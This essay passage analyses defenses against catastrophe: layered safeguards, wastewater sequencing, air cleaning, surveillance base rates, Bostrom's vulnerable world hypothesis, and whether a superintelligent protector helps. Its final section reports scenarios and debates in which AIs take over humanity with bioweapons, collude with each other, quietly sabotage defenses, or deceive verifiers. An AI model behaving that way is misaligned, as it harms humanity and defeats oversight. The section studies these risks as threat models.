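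Layers chosen to cover each other's weaknesses can also stop more attacks than layers that fail independently. A burglar who moves quickly may set off a motion sensor, while one who moves slowly enough to avoid it may still be inside when the guard arrives. If the sensor catches everyone the guard misses, nobody gets through, even though each safeguard is imperfect. Defenders therefore gain more from safeguards that fail in different circumstances than from extra copies of a good one.

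### Many fronts or many barriers

Having more places to defend can help or hurt, depending on whether all of them have to hold or just one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named these two cases. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009), in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, recount his example of a circular island where each resident builds one stretch of the dike. This is a weakest-link case because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. If the residents instead built complete rings, one inside another, it would be a best-shot case because the highest ring would protect everyone in the middle.

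People have different reasons to contribute in the two cases. A resident who neglects one stretch of the dike makes everyone's work useless, including his own, so he has a strong reason to do his share. With separate rings, each resident can hope that somebody else will build the high one. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to spend too little on shared protection in both cases, but that the problem is worse for best shots than for weakest links. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. When different organizations run the layers of a defense, each may therefore leave the hard work to the others.

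Attackers also respond to how defenses are arranged. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) modeled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender can expect to gain nothing, even with an advantage at each one, and sometimes gives up without spending anything.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, cover both arrangements in one model. Whichever side commits more force to a place wins it, ties go to the defender, and neither side sees the other's choices in advance. Say that avoiding any breach is worth $10 million to the defender and a breach is worth $4 million to the attacker. Their formulas then give these results:

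| | One place to defend | Three fronts that must all hold | Three barriers, one of which must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's average spending | $2 million | $4.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Chance that the attacker attacks | 40% | 100% | 13% |
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 58% | 7% |

The defender spends more than twice as much with three fronts as with one and still usually loses. He leaves all three undefended one time in six. The attacker strikes only one front, chosen at random. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) reports experiments in which people playing the attacker often struck only one front, even under rules for which theory predicts an attack on every front.

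With three barriers, the defender spends on at most one, chosen at random, and the attacker has to overpower all three because he doesn't know which one, if any, is defended. Much of the advantage therefore comes from secrecy. If the attacker could see the defender's spending before deciding, the defender would need to spend $4 million in total to make an attack unprofitable, whether there were three barriers or one.

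Humanity faces a combination of the two, with many routes to catastrophe and several barriers on each. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the difficulty of defense depends on the number of routes divided by the number of barriers on each. Twelve routes with four barriers each are as hard to defend as three routes with one barrier each, and if the number of routes doubles, every route needs twice as many barriers to keep defense equally hard. This is much less favorable to the defender than the simple multiplication, in which one more barrier makes up for ten times as many attacks. That multiplication holds only if a barrier stops 90% of attacks whatever the attacker does, but in the model the attacker can spend more to get past it.

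### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide humanity's protection from extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience ensures that some people survive and recover if it does. The probability that a particular threat causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the probability that it gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If *c* and *g* are each 10% and *e* is 1%, *p* is 1 in 10,000.

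Halving any of the three numbers halves *p*, so money is best spent on whichever is cheapest to halve. Because the easy improvements in any one layer eventually run out, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three layers. An exception is a threat that one layer can hardly affect, such as a large asteroid, whose impact would do global damage before anyone could respond.

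The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, because *g* and *e* already account for the failure of earlier layers. But estimating them from ordinary cases can mislead. Most disease outbreaks never become global catastrophes, but one designed to get past the response may be more likely to. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left interactions between the layers out of their analysis, so they don't say how large this effect could be.

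### An engineered pandemic

Defenders have several chances to prevent a terrorist group from releasing an engineered virus. An informer may report the group, a company may refuse to sell it DNA, or its members may lack the skill to make the virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest restricting access to dangerous information, which would hinder many such groups whatever disease they planned to use.

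If the group succeeds, the virus still has to spread from person to person, which gives defenders time to respond. When infections double every three days, health officials who respond at 1,000 infections act 30 days earlier than those who wait for a million. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting the damage early, keeping response teams ready, and making sure the disaster can't disable the plan for dealing with it, as a power cut could if the plan were stored only on computers.

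To cause extinction directly, the virus would also have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges with people living in them at all times, so that nobody would have to notice the danger and get inside first. Nick Beckstead has argued that new shelters would add little, because submarines, existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide some of this protection.

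A virus that leaves infected people feeling well for several weeks could weaken two of these layers, because the outbreak will be large before anyone responds and travelers may already have carried the virus to remote places. A group skilled enough to get past prevention is also more likely to know this and choose such a virus. If the group wants nobody to survive, it can study the plans for shelters too. Even a good response may weaken another layer, since travel restrictions that slow the virus could also delay research on a treatment.

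These links make the three layers less effective than three independent ones, but the group still has to make a virus, get it past a worldwide response, and reach people who have cut themselves off. These are different problems, and solving the first does not guarantee solving the others.

### Attackers who look for the shared weakness

If 1% of attacks can pass all five layers, an intelligent attacker will look for one of those. Someone who can buy the same security software as his target can test an attack in private until it works. Five layers that share a weakness may then provide little more protection than one.

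Defenders can make this search harder by keeping some layers secret, changing them, and choosing ones that fail for different reasons. Bianco also recommends deception, such as planting false information where only an intruder would find it, so that he can't trust what he learns. Some layers are hard to rehearse against. A terrorist can learn a lot from how governments handled Covid-19, but he can't test a new virus against the world's response without releasing it.

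Layers can also help defenders find weaknesses before a disaster. If the five layers are independent, 10,000 attacks produce about ten that pass three layers and one that passes four, with only a 9.5% chance that any passes all five. Defenders who investigate these near misses can repair the layers that failed. But an attack that exploits a weakness in every layer produces no near miss, so defenders may not discover the weakness until the disaster happens.

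A company can learn from that first disaster, but no one would be left to learn from human extinction. At 100 attacks a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one attack gets through even five independent layers within a thousand years.

### Threats with fewer layers

Some threats leave no room for one or more of the layers. The table applies the division by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues to four cases.

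| Threat | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Stop the group or deny it the means | Contain the outbreak | Isolated people and shelters |
| Large asteroid | Find and deflect it | Almost none, as the damage is global at once | Stored food and other ways to grow it |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Better warning systems and launch procedures | Few chances, as one decision can launch many missiles | Stored food, if smoke blocks the sunlight |
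| Vacuum decay from an experiment | Don't run the experiment | None | None |

Prevention is the only defense against vacuum decay. It can still have layers if several independent safety reviews can each stop the experiment, but the reviews are useless if the reviewers all rely on the same mistaken theory.

A threat can be manageable even when one layer of defense is missing. Astronomers, for example, have found nearly all the large asteroids. The worst case is an attacker who can choose the method, act unnoticed, and cause irreversible harm in one step. The asymmetry argument applies fully to such an attacker, because he only has to get past prevention.

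Layering is the best answer to premise 2 when an attack takes many steps and defenders can interrupt it at several of them for different reasons. Most intrusions into computer networks fit this description, as do plots that need money, materials and the silence of many people. An engineered pandemic fits it only partly, because it must pass all three layers to cause extinction but could kill a large share of humanity after passing only the first two.

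## Detection and protection without a list of threats

According to premise 5, protecting humanity depends on establishing that no workable threat exists, but fire safety doesn't require anyone to list every way a fire could start or claim that there won't be one. A smoke detector goes off whether a fire started with a candle, a faulty heater or an arsonist. A fire door slows the flames in every case, and a shopkeeper who locks up the petrol makes arson harder without knowing who might attempt it.

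All of these are threat-agnostic defenses, meaning they detect or protect against threats even when defenders don't know in advance which one will come. Defenders against catastrophes can likewise look for an effect that many threats share, block a route that many threats take, or watch the people, materials and equipment that any of them would need. Pandemics are a good test of this approach because the list of possible pathogens is very long and an attacker could add to it.

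### Sequencing whatever is in the sewage

Health departments mostly monitor wastewater with tests that each look for one known virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample whatever organism it came from, so it can pick up a virus that nobody has described. A program works roughly like this:

1. A sampler at a sewage plant collects a little water at intervals over 24 hours.
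2. Technicians concentrate the viruses and extract their RNA or DNA.
3. A machine sequences up to a billion short stretches of it, known as reads.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and calculates each one's share of the total.
5. Analysts look for reads that are suspicious in themselves, such as a known virus carrying a foreign gene, and for any sequence whose share keeps growing.

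*Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* calls the search for suspicious sequences "static detection" and the search for growth "dynamic detection". Static detection can work from a single sample, but it requires knowing what dangerous or engineered sequences look like, so it still depends partly on a list of threats.

Dynamic detection needs less prior knowledge because it looks for the growth of an infection as it spreads from person to person. If cases double every week, a virus that accounts for 10 in a billion sequencing reads this week should account for about 20 next week and 640 in six weeks. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed comparing many sites with their historical baselines to find such growth, even in organisms unknown to science.

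Noise makes detection difficult, because rain dilutes sewage and the bacteria living in the pipes change from week to week. If a program tracks 100,000 unidentified sequences and 1 in 10,000 doubles by chance for several weeks running, analysts would have ten false alarms to investigate, along with perhaps one real outbreak.

### How many people catch it first

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combines data from four sequencing studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. When 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, about 240 of every billion sequencing reads came from the virus in the most sensitive study, and 0.4 per billion in the least sensitive.

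Suppose analysts raise the alarm after 100 reads from a new virus. A site would need about 430 million reads a week at the higher sensitivity, or 260 billion at the lower, to reach that count by the time 1% of the population has caught the virus. Reaching it by 0.01% takes about a hundred times as many reads. Grimm and colleagues converted these read counts into yearly costs for one site. The ranges in the table show how much the studies differ.

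| Virus and method | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2, with probes for known viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because it spreads through feces. The probes in the last row pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. They cut the cost of an alarm at 0.01% by a factor of 24 to 29 in the two studies that used them, which gives a rough idea of how much more detection costs without a list. They may also make the system less sensitive to a virus that isn't on the list.

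Programs have grown much larger since those studies. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents data from CASPER, a network of 27 sites covering 13 million people. The network sequenced 1,206 samples between December 2023 and December 2025, at about a billion read pairs each. By the estimates of Grimm and colleagues, a billion reads a week would reveal a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after 0.4% of people had caught it, at the sensitivity of the most sensitive study, or 1.7%, at that of the next. In a city of a million, that is 4,300 or 17,000 people. At the lowest sensitivity, everyone could catch the virus before analysts had the 100 reads they needed.

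Newer estimates are more encouraging. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, estimates that when 1 in 1,000 people have SARS-CoV-2, detecting it in one sample costs roughly $1,000 in sequencing for municipal wastewater and about $75 for airplane wastewater. McLaren and his colleagues at SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, compared pooled waste from flights into Boston with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. The share of human viruses was typically 13 times larger in the airplane waste, apparently because it contained fewer bacteria from sewer pipes. The comparison covers only four days at one airport, and airplane samples come from far fewer people, so they may miss rare infections.

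Speed matters as much as sensitivity. *Building a three day early warning* announces a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut SecureBio's total processing time from 14 days to 3. If infections double every 3 days, an alarm raised 11 days earlier comes when there are about one-thirteenth as many infections.

The successes so far involve known viruses. Sequencing found measles in the wastewater of two US states before anyone had reported a case there, according to Lungfish's *2025 annual report* (2026). CASPER's data also follow the rise and fall of influenza and SARS-CoV-2. These results show that sequencing can give early warning, but they don't test whether analysts would recognize a new virus in time.

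*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) models three ways to decide when to sequence: waiting for patients with symptoms, using wearable sensors, and sampling the environment continuously. Environmental sampling improved detection most for a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2. Its advantage over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily, made people infectious quickly or made most of them visibly ill. Environmental sampling therefore helps most against a virus that spreads unnoticed. HIV, for example, had infected people for decades before doctors noticed AIDS in 1981. In a similar but faster epidemic, an alarm triggered when even 1% of people were infected would come at a far earlier stage than doctors' discovery of AIDS did.

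Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines that sewage from three large cities contains a sequence that differs by 15% from known influenza. It warns that without rules for deciding what to do next, a detection system could become "an expensive data generator". Funding is another obstacle. In a separate report, the Center for Health Security (2026) says that US federal funding for genomic surveillance fell from about $360 million a year to about $155 million in the 2026 budget year. The earlier funding had paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population.

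### Cleaning the air

A virus that spreads through the air has to get from one person's lungs to another's. Anything that removes particles from the air makes this harder, whichever virus they contain. In the standard model by William Wells and Richard Riley, the chance of infection in a room with well-mixed air is

1 − e^(−*d*),

where *d* is the dose a person inhales, measured so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. Doubling the supply of clean air halves *d*.

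Suppose an office replaces its air twice an hour, and someone who spends the day there with an infected colleague has a 40% chance of catching the virus. With 12 air changes an hour, the chance falls to about 8%. If the healthy person instead wears a respirator that removes 90% of the particles, the chance falls to 5%, and with both measures it is below 1%.

Respirators fit the face tightly and filter the air the wearer breathes in. The common N95 must stop at least 95% of test particles of the size that is hardest to catch. Because some air leaks around the edges, a well-fitted N95 is counted as reducing exposure only by a factor of ten under US workplace rules. The factor is 50 for reusable masks that cover the whole face.

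How well respirators protect people depends heavily on when they wear them. In a large US trial that Lewis Radonovich and colleagues published in 2019, influenza was about as common among health workers assigned N95 respirators (8.2%) as among those assigned surgical masks (7.2%). The workers wore their respirators or masks only near patients, so they could catch influenza elsewhere. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well respirators would protect people who wore them all day during a deadly pandemic, but it is a reason not to treat laboratory figures as measures of protection in practice.

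Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes in the air. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so engineers mount them to shine above people's heads. Roderick Escombe and colleagues tested such lamps in a Lima hospital by sending air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. With the lamps off, 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis, compared with 9.5% with the lamps on.

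Far-UVC, a newer type, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the skin, so it can shine on a whole occupied room. In a 2022 experiment by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, it reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Nobody has yet shown in a large trial how many infections it prevents. The lamps produce some ozone, and there is little evidence about the effects of exposure over many years.

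Protecting people from a disease in one place can fail because they catch it in another. During a measles outbreak in 1941, Wells found that 13% of susceptible children in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, possibly because the children also met on buses and at home.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and 40% of infections happen at home. If clean air prevents 90% of infections everywhere else, each case still causes

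3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 1.38

new cases, and the epidemic keeps growing, though far more slowly. Preventing a third of the infections at home as well would bring the number just below 1, and the epidemic would die out. Nobody would need to identify the virus first, but somebody would have to install the equipment before the outbreak. Respirators also need an alarm, since few people will wear one every day in case a pandemic has begun.

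These measures do little against a pathogen that spreads through food, water, insects or touch. An attacker who knows that buildings have clean air could choose such a pathogen, but would give up airborne spread, which has often been the fastest route.

### Ten thousand innocent people for each plotter

Controls on fissile material and DNA synthesis work by monitoring what an attacker needs, but if a weapon required nothing scarce, defenders would have to monitor people instead.

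Suppose 1 person in 10 million is planning mass harm, and a monitoring system flags 99% of these plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. For a world population of 8 billion, the numbers are as follows.

| | Plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | about 8 billion |
| Flagged | 792 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 8 | nearly 8 billion |

The system flags about 10,000 innocent people for each real plotter it flags, so a flagged person has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plotter, even though the system seems very accurate. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy.

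A second check would help. If it were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 10 innocent people per plotter would remain, and the two checks together would catch 98% of plotters. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. If the first check flags an innocent microbiologist for growing dangerous bacteria, the second is likely to flag them too.

Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms. If only a million people had the skills for some kind of attack, the system would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, few enough for investigators to check each one. The ratio of innocent people to plotters among those flagged would stay the same unless plotters were more common in that group.

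The system also misses eight of the 800 plotters. If any one plotter could destroy civilization, the system would have to catch all 800. With a 99% chance of catching each, independently, its chance of catching them all is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, it could miss no more than about 1 plotter in 7,600 on average. The attackers again have the full advantage of needing only one success, though in reality most plotters would lack the skill to carry out their plans.

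### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention made that skill unnecessary. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people rarely know how dangerous an idea is before they have it, and they can't uninvent it afterwards.

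His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, rather than fissile material. Before 1933, nobody could have put this weapon on a list of threats. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and somebody would eventually have rediscovered the secret. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world.

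Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

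Bostrom considers other remedies before turning to surveillance. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from weapons that individuals can use by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers a disaster would take. If that number could lie anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

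He concludes that general protection would take extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check whatever it flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop states from using such weapons themselves and compel reluctant ones to police their citizens, since an attacker might need only one unmonitored country.

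### Objections to watching everyone

The most serious objection is that a system able to stop any plotter could also stop any dissident. A government that controlled it might never lose power, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. He also quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it.

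Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could show officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He thinks that even an overall increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. But he says more study is needed on whether such safeguards would work in practice, and he doesn't estimate either risk. Without those estimates, he gives a reason for more surveillance but can't show that it outweighs the reasons against it, and he doesn't claim that it does.

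Errors matter much less if a flag leads only to a quick check than if it leads to prison. Even 8 million false alarms a day, at ten minutes each, would take fewer than 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. For prison, Bostrom expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after attacks had destroyed a few great cities. In the example with 800 plotters, the system's false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 innocent person in 100,000, to reach that ratio.

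Bostrom argues that governments may act too late if they wait until a black ball appears. Only days or hours may pass between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its first use, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore suggests that states could build one in advance and leave most of its powers unused. That makes abuse easier, since a future government would only have to switch the system on. International agreement could take even longer than building the system. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament.

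Another difficulty for premise 5 is that the officers have to recognize preparations for an attack. Bostrom concedes that this depends on whether those preparations look different from permitted behavior. If everyone knew how to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the software could look for people doing so. But it couldn't distinguish the first person to discover the method from someone repairing a lamp. Watching everyone therefore removes the need to list threats in advance only if the defenders learn of each new threat before anybody uses it.

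Bostrom also recommends more limited steps, such as tracking key laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. These measures have fewer drawbacks, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and might protect people only for a time.

### Threats that defeat a general defense

Some threats, such as vacuum decay, give no warning, and others give warning too late. A long-range nuclear missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and a new vaccine takes months to develop. An attacker can also shorten the warning by infecting many people in different cities at once.

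Threats built to look normal are the hardest to detect. A virus could cause only a mild cold for the first few months, so analysts who noticed it spreading would see no reason for alarm. A plotter could do all his work in a laboratory that employs him to handle the same organisms. Cleaning the air with filters and lamps would still stop much of such a virus's spread, because they work whether or not the virus looks dangerous.

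Premise 5 is therefore false for threats that have to spread slowly enough for defenders to respond, or take a route that defenders can block. Defenders can prevent much of the harm from these threats without showing that no threat exists. The premise is harder to reject for an attack that does its damage at once, needs nothing scarce and resembles ordinary activity until it happens. Against such an attack, defenders would need some assurance that nobody can carry it out or that anyone who could is very unlikely to try, and they can't estimate either probability from the urn.

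## Whether a superintelligent defender escapes the asymmetry

General defenses fail partly because people are slow and overlook things. An aligned superintelligence charged with protecting humanity should be much faster and miss much less. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom hoped it could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the misuse of nanotechnology that builds things atom by atom. He also thought that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risks of building it at some point.

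Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar case in the draft of a chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that a friendly AI could help with nanotechnology and nearly every other problem if it came first, whereas surviving nanotechnology first would still leave the dangers of AI ahead. He didn't think defense was easy, since guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and no shield can deflect a nuclear explosion. He hoped the friendly AI would get far ahead before any attacker had comparable abilities, much as humans, only slightly ahead of chimpanzees, ended up with all the technology.

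### What a protector could add

A superintelligent protector would have several advantages, which bear on different premises of the asymmetry argument.

| Advantage | Premise it weakens | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Faster search | 4, because the protector can cover a larger threat space | Threats that only slow experiments can reveal |
| A head start | 5, because the protector can build defenses before attackers are ready | Attackers who catch up |
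| Control of key resources | 5, because a workable threat is harmless if nobody has the means | Threats that need nothing scarce |
| Better proofs | 3 and 4, because one proof can cover many cases | Systems that nobody designed, such as the human body |

None of these changes premise 1, since one workable threat is still enough for a catastrophe. But speed can make an attacker much less likely to reach one before the protector does. Suppose both search the same list of possible threats in random order, and the protector neutralizes each threat as soon as it finds it. If the protector is 1,000 times as fast, the attacker has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching any particular threat first. With 1,000 threats on the list, he has a 39% chance of reaching at least one first, which falls to 0.05% if the protector is a million times as fast.

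Fast thinking doesn't speed up everything else, though. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks a million times as fast as people and orders custom proteins by courier to build its first tiny machines. This takes about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI, and it would spend most of that time waiting for deliveries. An attacker with the same abilities would also need only a week.

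Better proofs help most when the protector can choose what to build. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but points out that engineers don't have to. To certify a bridge for 30-ton vehicles, they design a bridge they understand and leave a safety margin. A protector could likewise replace vulnerable software with programs that come with proofs, but it couldn't so easily replace vulnerable parts of the human body, such as the lungs.

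### Protecting people without a single guardian

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks a single powerful protector is the wrong goal. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI becomes superhuman by 2027. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030. Once nearly everyone carries them, it triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

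Buterin objects that the attacker gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, filters and germicidal lamps in buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread 18-fold, which is about enough to stop measles, since each case typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune.

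The multiplication assumes that the measures work everywhere. If they cover only 80% of contacts, a disease that would otherwise spread to 15 people per case still spreads to

15 × (0.2 + 0.8/18), or about 3.7,

and the epidemic continues. Buterin doesn't claim that people would win easily. He thinks that even a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. This is a useful addition to the usual case for defense, because the defender then doesn't have to stop every attack. But it gives no protection against an attacker who has nothing to lose or who is confident of succeeding.

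He is more optimistic about software. If everyone has superhuman bug finders, developers can run them before release and leave attackers nothing to find. He expects flaws to remain in unimportant programs and wherever people's intentions are too complicated to state precisely, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Against manipulation, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that they don't face a superhuman persuader alone. He calls this general approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves.

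Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better where feasible, but says it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. He also notes that armor may not decide a war. Even with a power grid that no AI could hack, France would have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

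In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His point applies to most defensive technology, since people may not build a defense even when they could do so in time. Buterin acknowledges that many of his proposals would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world.

### One protector or many

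Yudkowsky's chapter also sorts strategies by how many AI builders have to succeed at making their AI friendly. If the first superintelligence can restrain all later ones, only its builders have to succeed. If friendly AIs can contain a few hostile ones, it is enough for most builders to succeed. But if one hostile AI could destroy humanity and no friendly AI could prevent people from building it, every builder would have to succeed. He thought this last case unlikely, but believed humanity would be doomed in it because someone would eventually fail.

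Whether one protector is safer than many depends on which of these cases is real. Suppose each superintelligence has a 5% chance of turning out hostile. The table gives the chance of disaster with one AI and with ten equally powerful ones.

| | Disaster if any AI is hostile | Disaster only if most are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 5% | 5% |
| Ten AIs, independent of each other | 40% | less than 3 in a million |
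| Ten AIs that all turn out alike | 5% | 5% |

If AIs are independent, having ten is eight times as dangerous as having one when a single hostile AI is enough to cause disaster, but far safer when the others can contain it. The asymmetry argument applies to the first case. Buterin's proposals are meant to bring about the second.

The bottom row may be closer to the truth than the middle one. Abram Demski, replying under Kokotajlo's post, expects that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, so their AIs could share the same faults. He adds that people would also depend on AI to develop the defenses. If the best AIs were hostile and working together, they could quietly fail to develop the defenses that would stop them.

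People also disagree about whether hostile AIs would work together. Lukas Finnveden thinks several of them could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson replies that one might do better by betraying the others to humans, who can back their promises with courts and contracts. Thane Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI was keeping it, since any tools it supplied to help might exploit bugs in people's proof checkers. An interactive proof would limit a dishonest AI's ability to deceive people, but only if the claim is stated precisely and the verifier works correctly.

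A world with many comparable AIs may not last, either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Buterin explained that a lead stays the same if every AI's power grows exponentially, but widens if growth is faster than that. Suppose two projects double their capabilities every six months and one is six months behind. The leader is always twice as capable. If a project's capability is instead 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months until its growth becomes explosive, the rival six months behind has a capability of 1/(*m* + 6). The leader is then 1.25 times as capable as its rival when it has 24 months to go, and seven times as capable when it has one.

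Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects making an AI safe to set a company back by more than that. Davidson considers a six-month lead manageable, because building factories and defenses would take years. Both could be right about different attacks, since six months matters far more if an attack takes only a week and a courier than if it requires an army.

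Even a defender with an equally capable AI may be at a disadvantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI under human control has to obey the law, because the people or companies controlling it are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI doesn't. People also depend on air, water and food in ways machines don't. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* gives the crude example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Humanity would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed habitats, while the attacker would need no protection from its own weapon.

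A single dominant protector avoids most of these problems. It could stop weaker attackers as they appeared without proving that no workable threat exists, so premise 5 would be false for attacks it could foresee. But people would need assurance about the protector itself, and nobody could resist it if that assurance was wrong. Buterin worries that building one dominant AI could make humanity less safe for this reason, especially if it becomes part of the military. Kokotajlo shares that worry, although he thinks attack generally beats defense when AI is involved. He would prefer that countries jointly govern the development of advanced AI.

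### Succeeding every century

The protector would also have to keep succeeding for as long as humanity lasts. If *r*ₜ is the risk of an existential catastrophe in century *t*, given survival until then, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ).

If a defense has a constant 0.1% risk of failing each century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 0.1% but halves every century, the total risk over all time is less than 0.2%.

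| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1%, then halving each century | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1%, then falling by a tenth each century | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 93% | 91% | 0 |

The third row is an example from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He says zero risk is impossible and warns that aiming for it could backfire. He recommends getting this century's risk very low and then continuing to reduce it, so that the total risk over humanity's whole future stays within a fixed limit.

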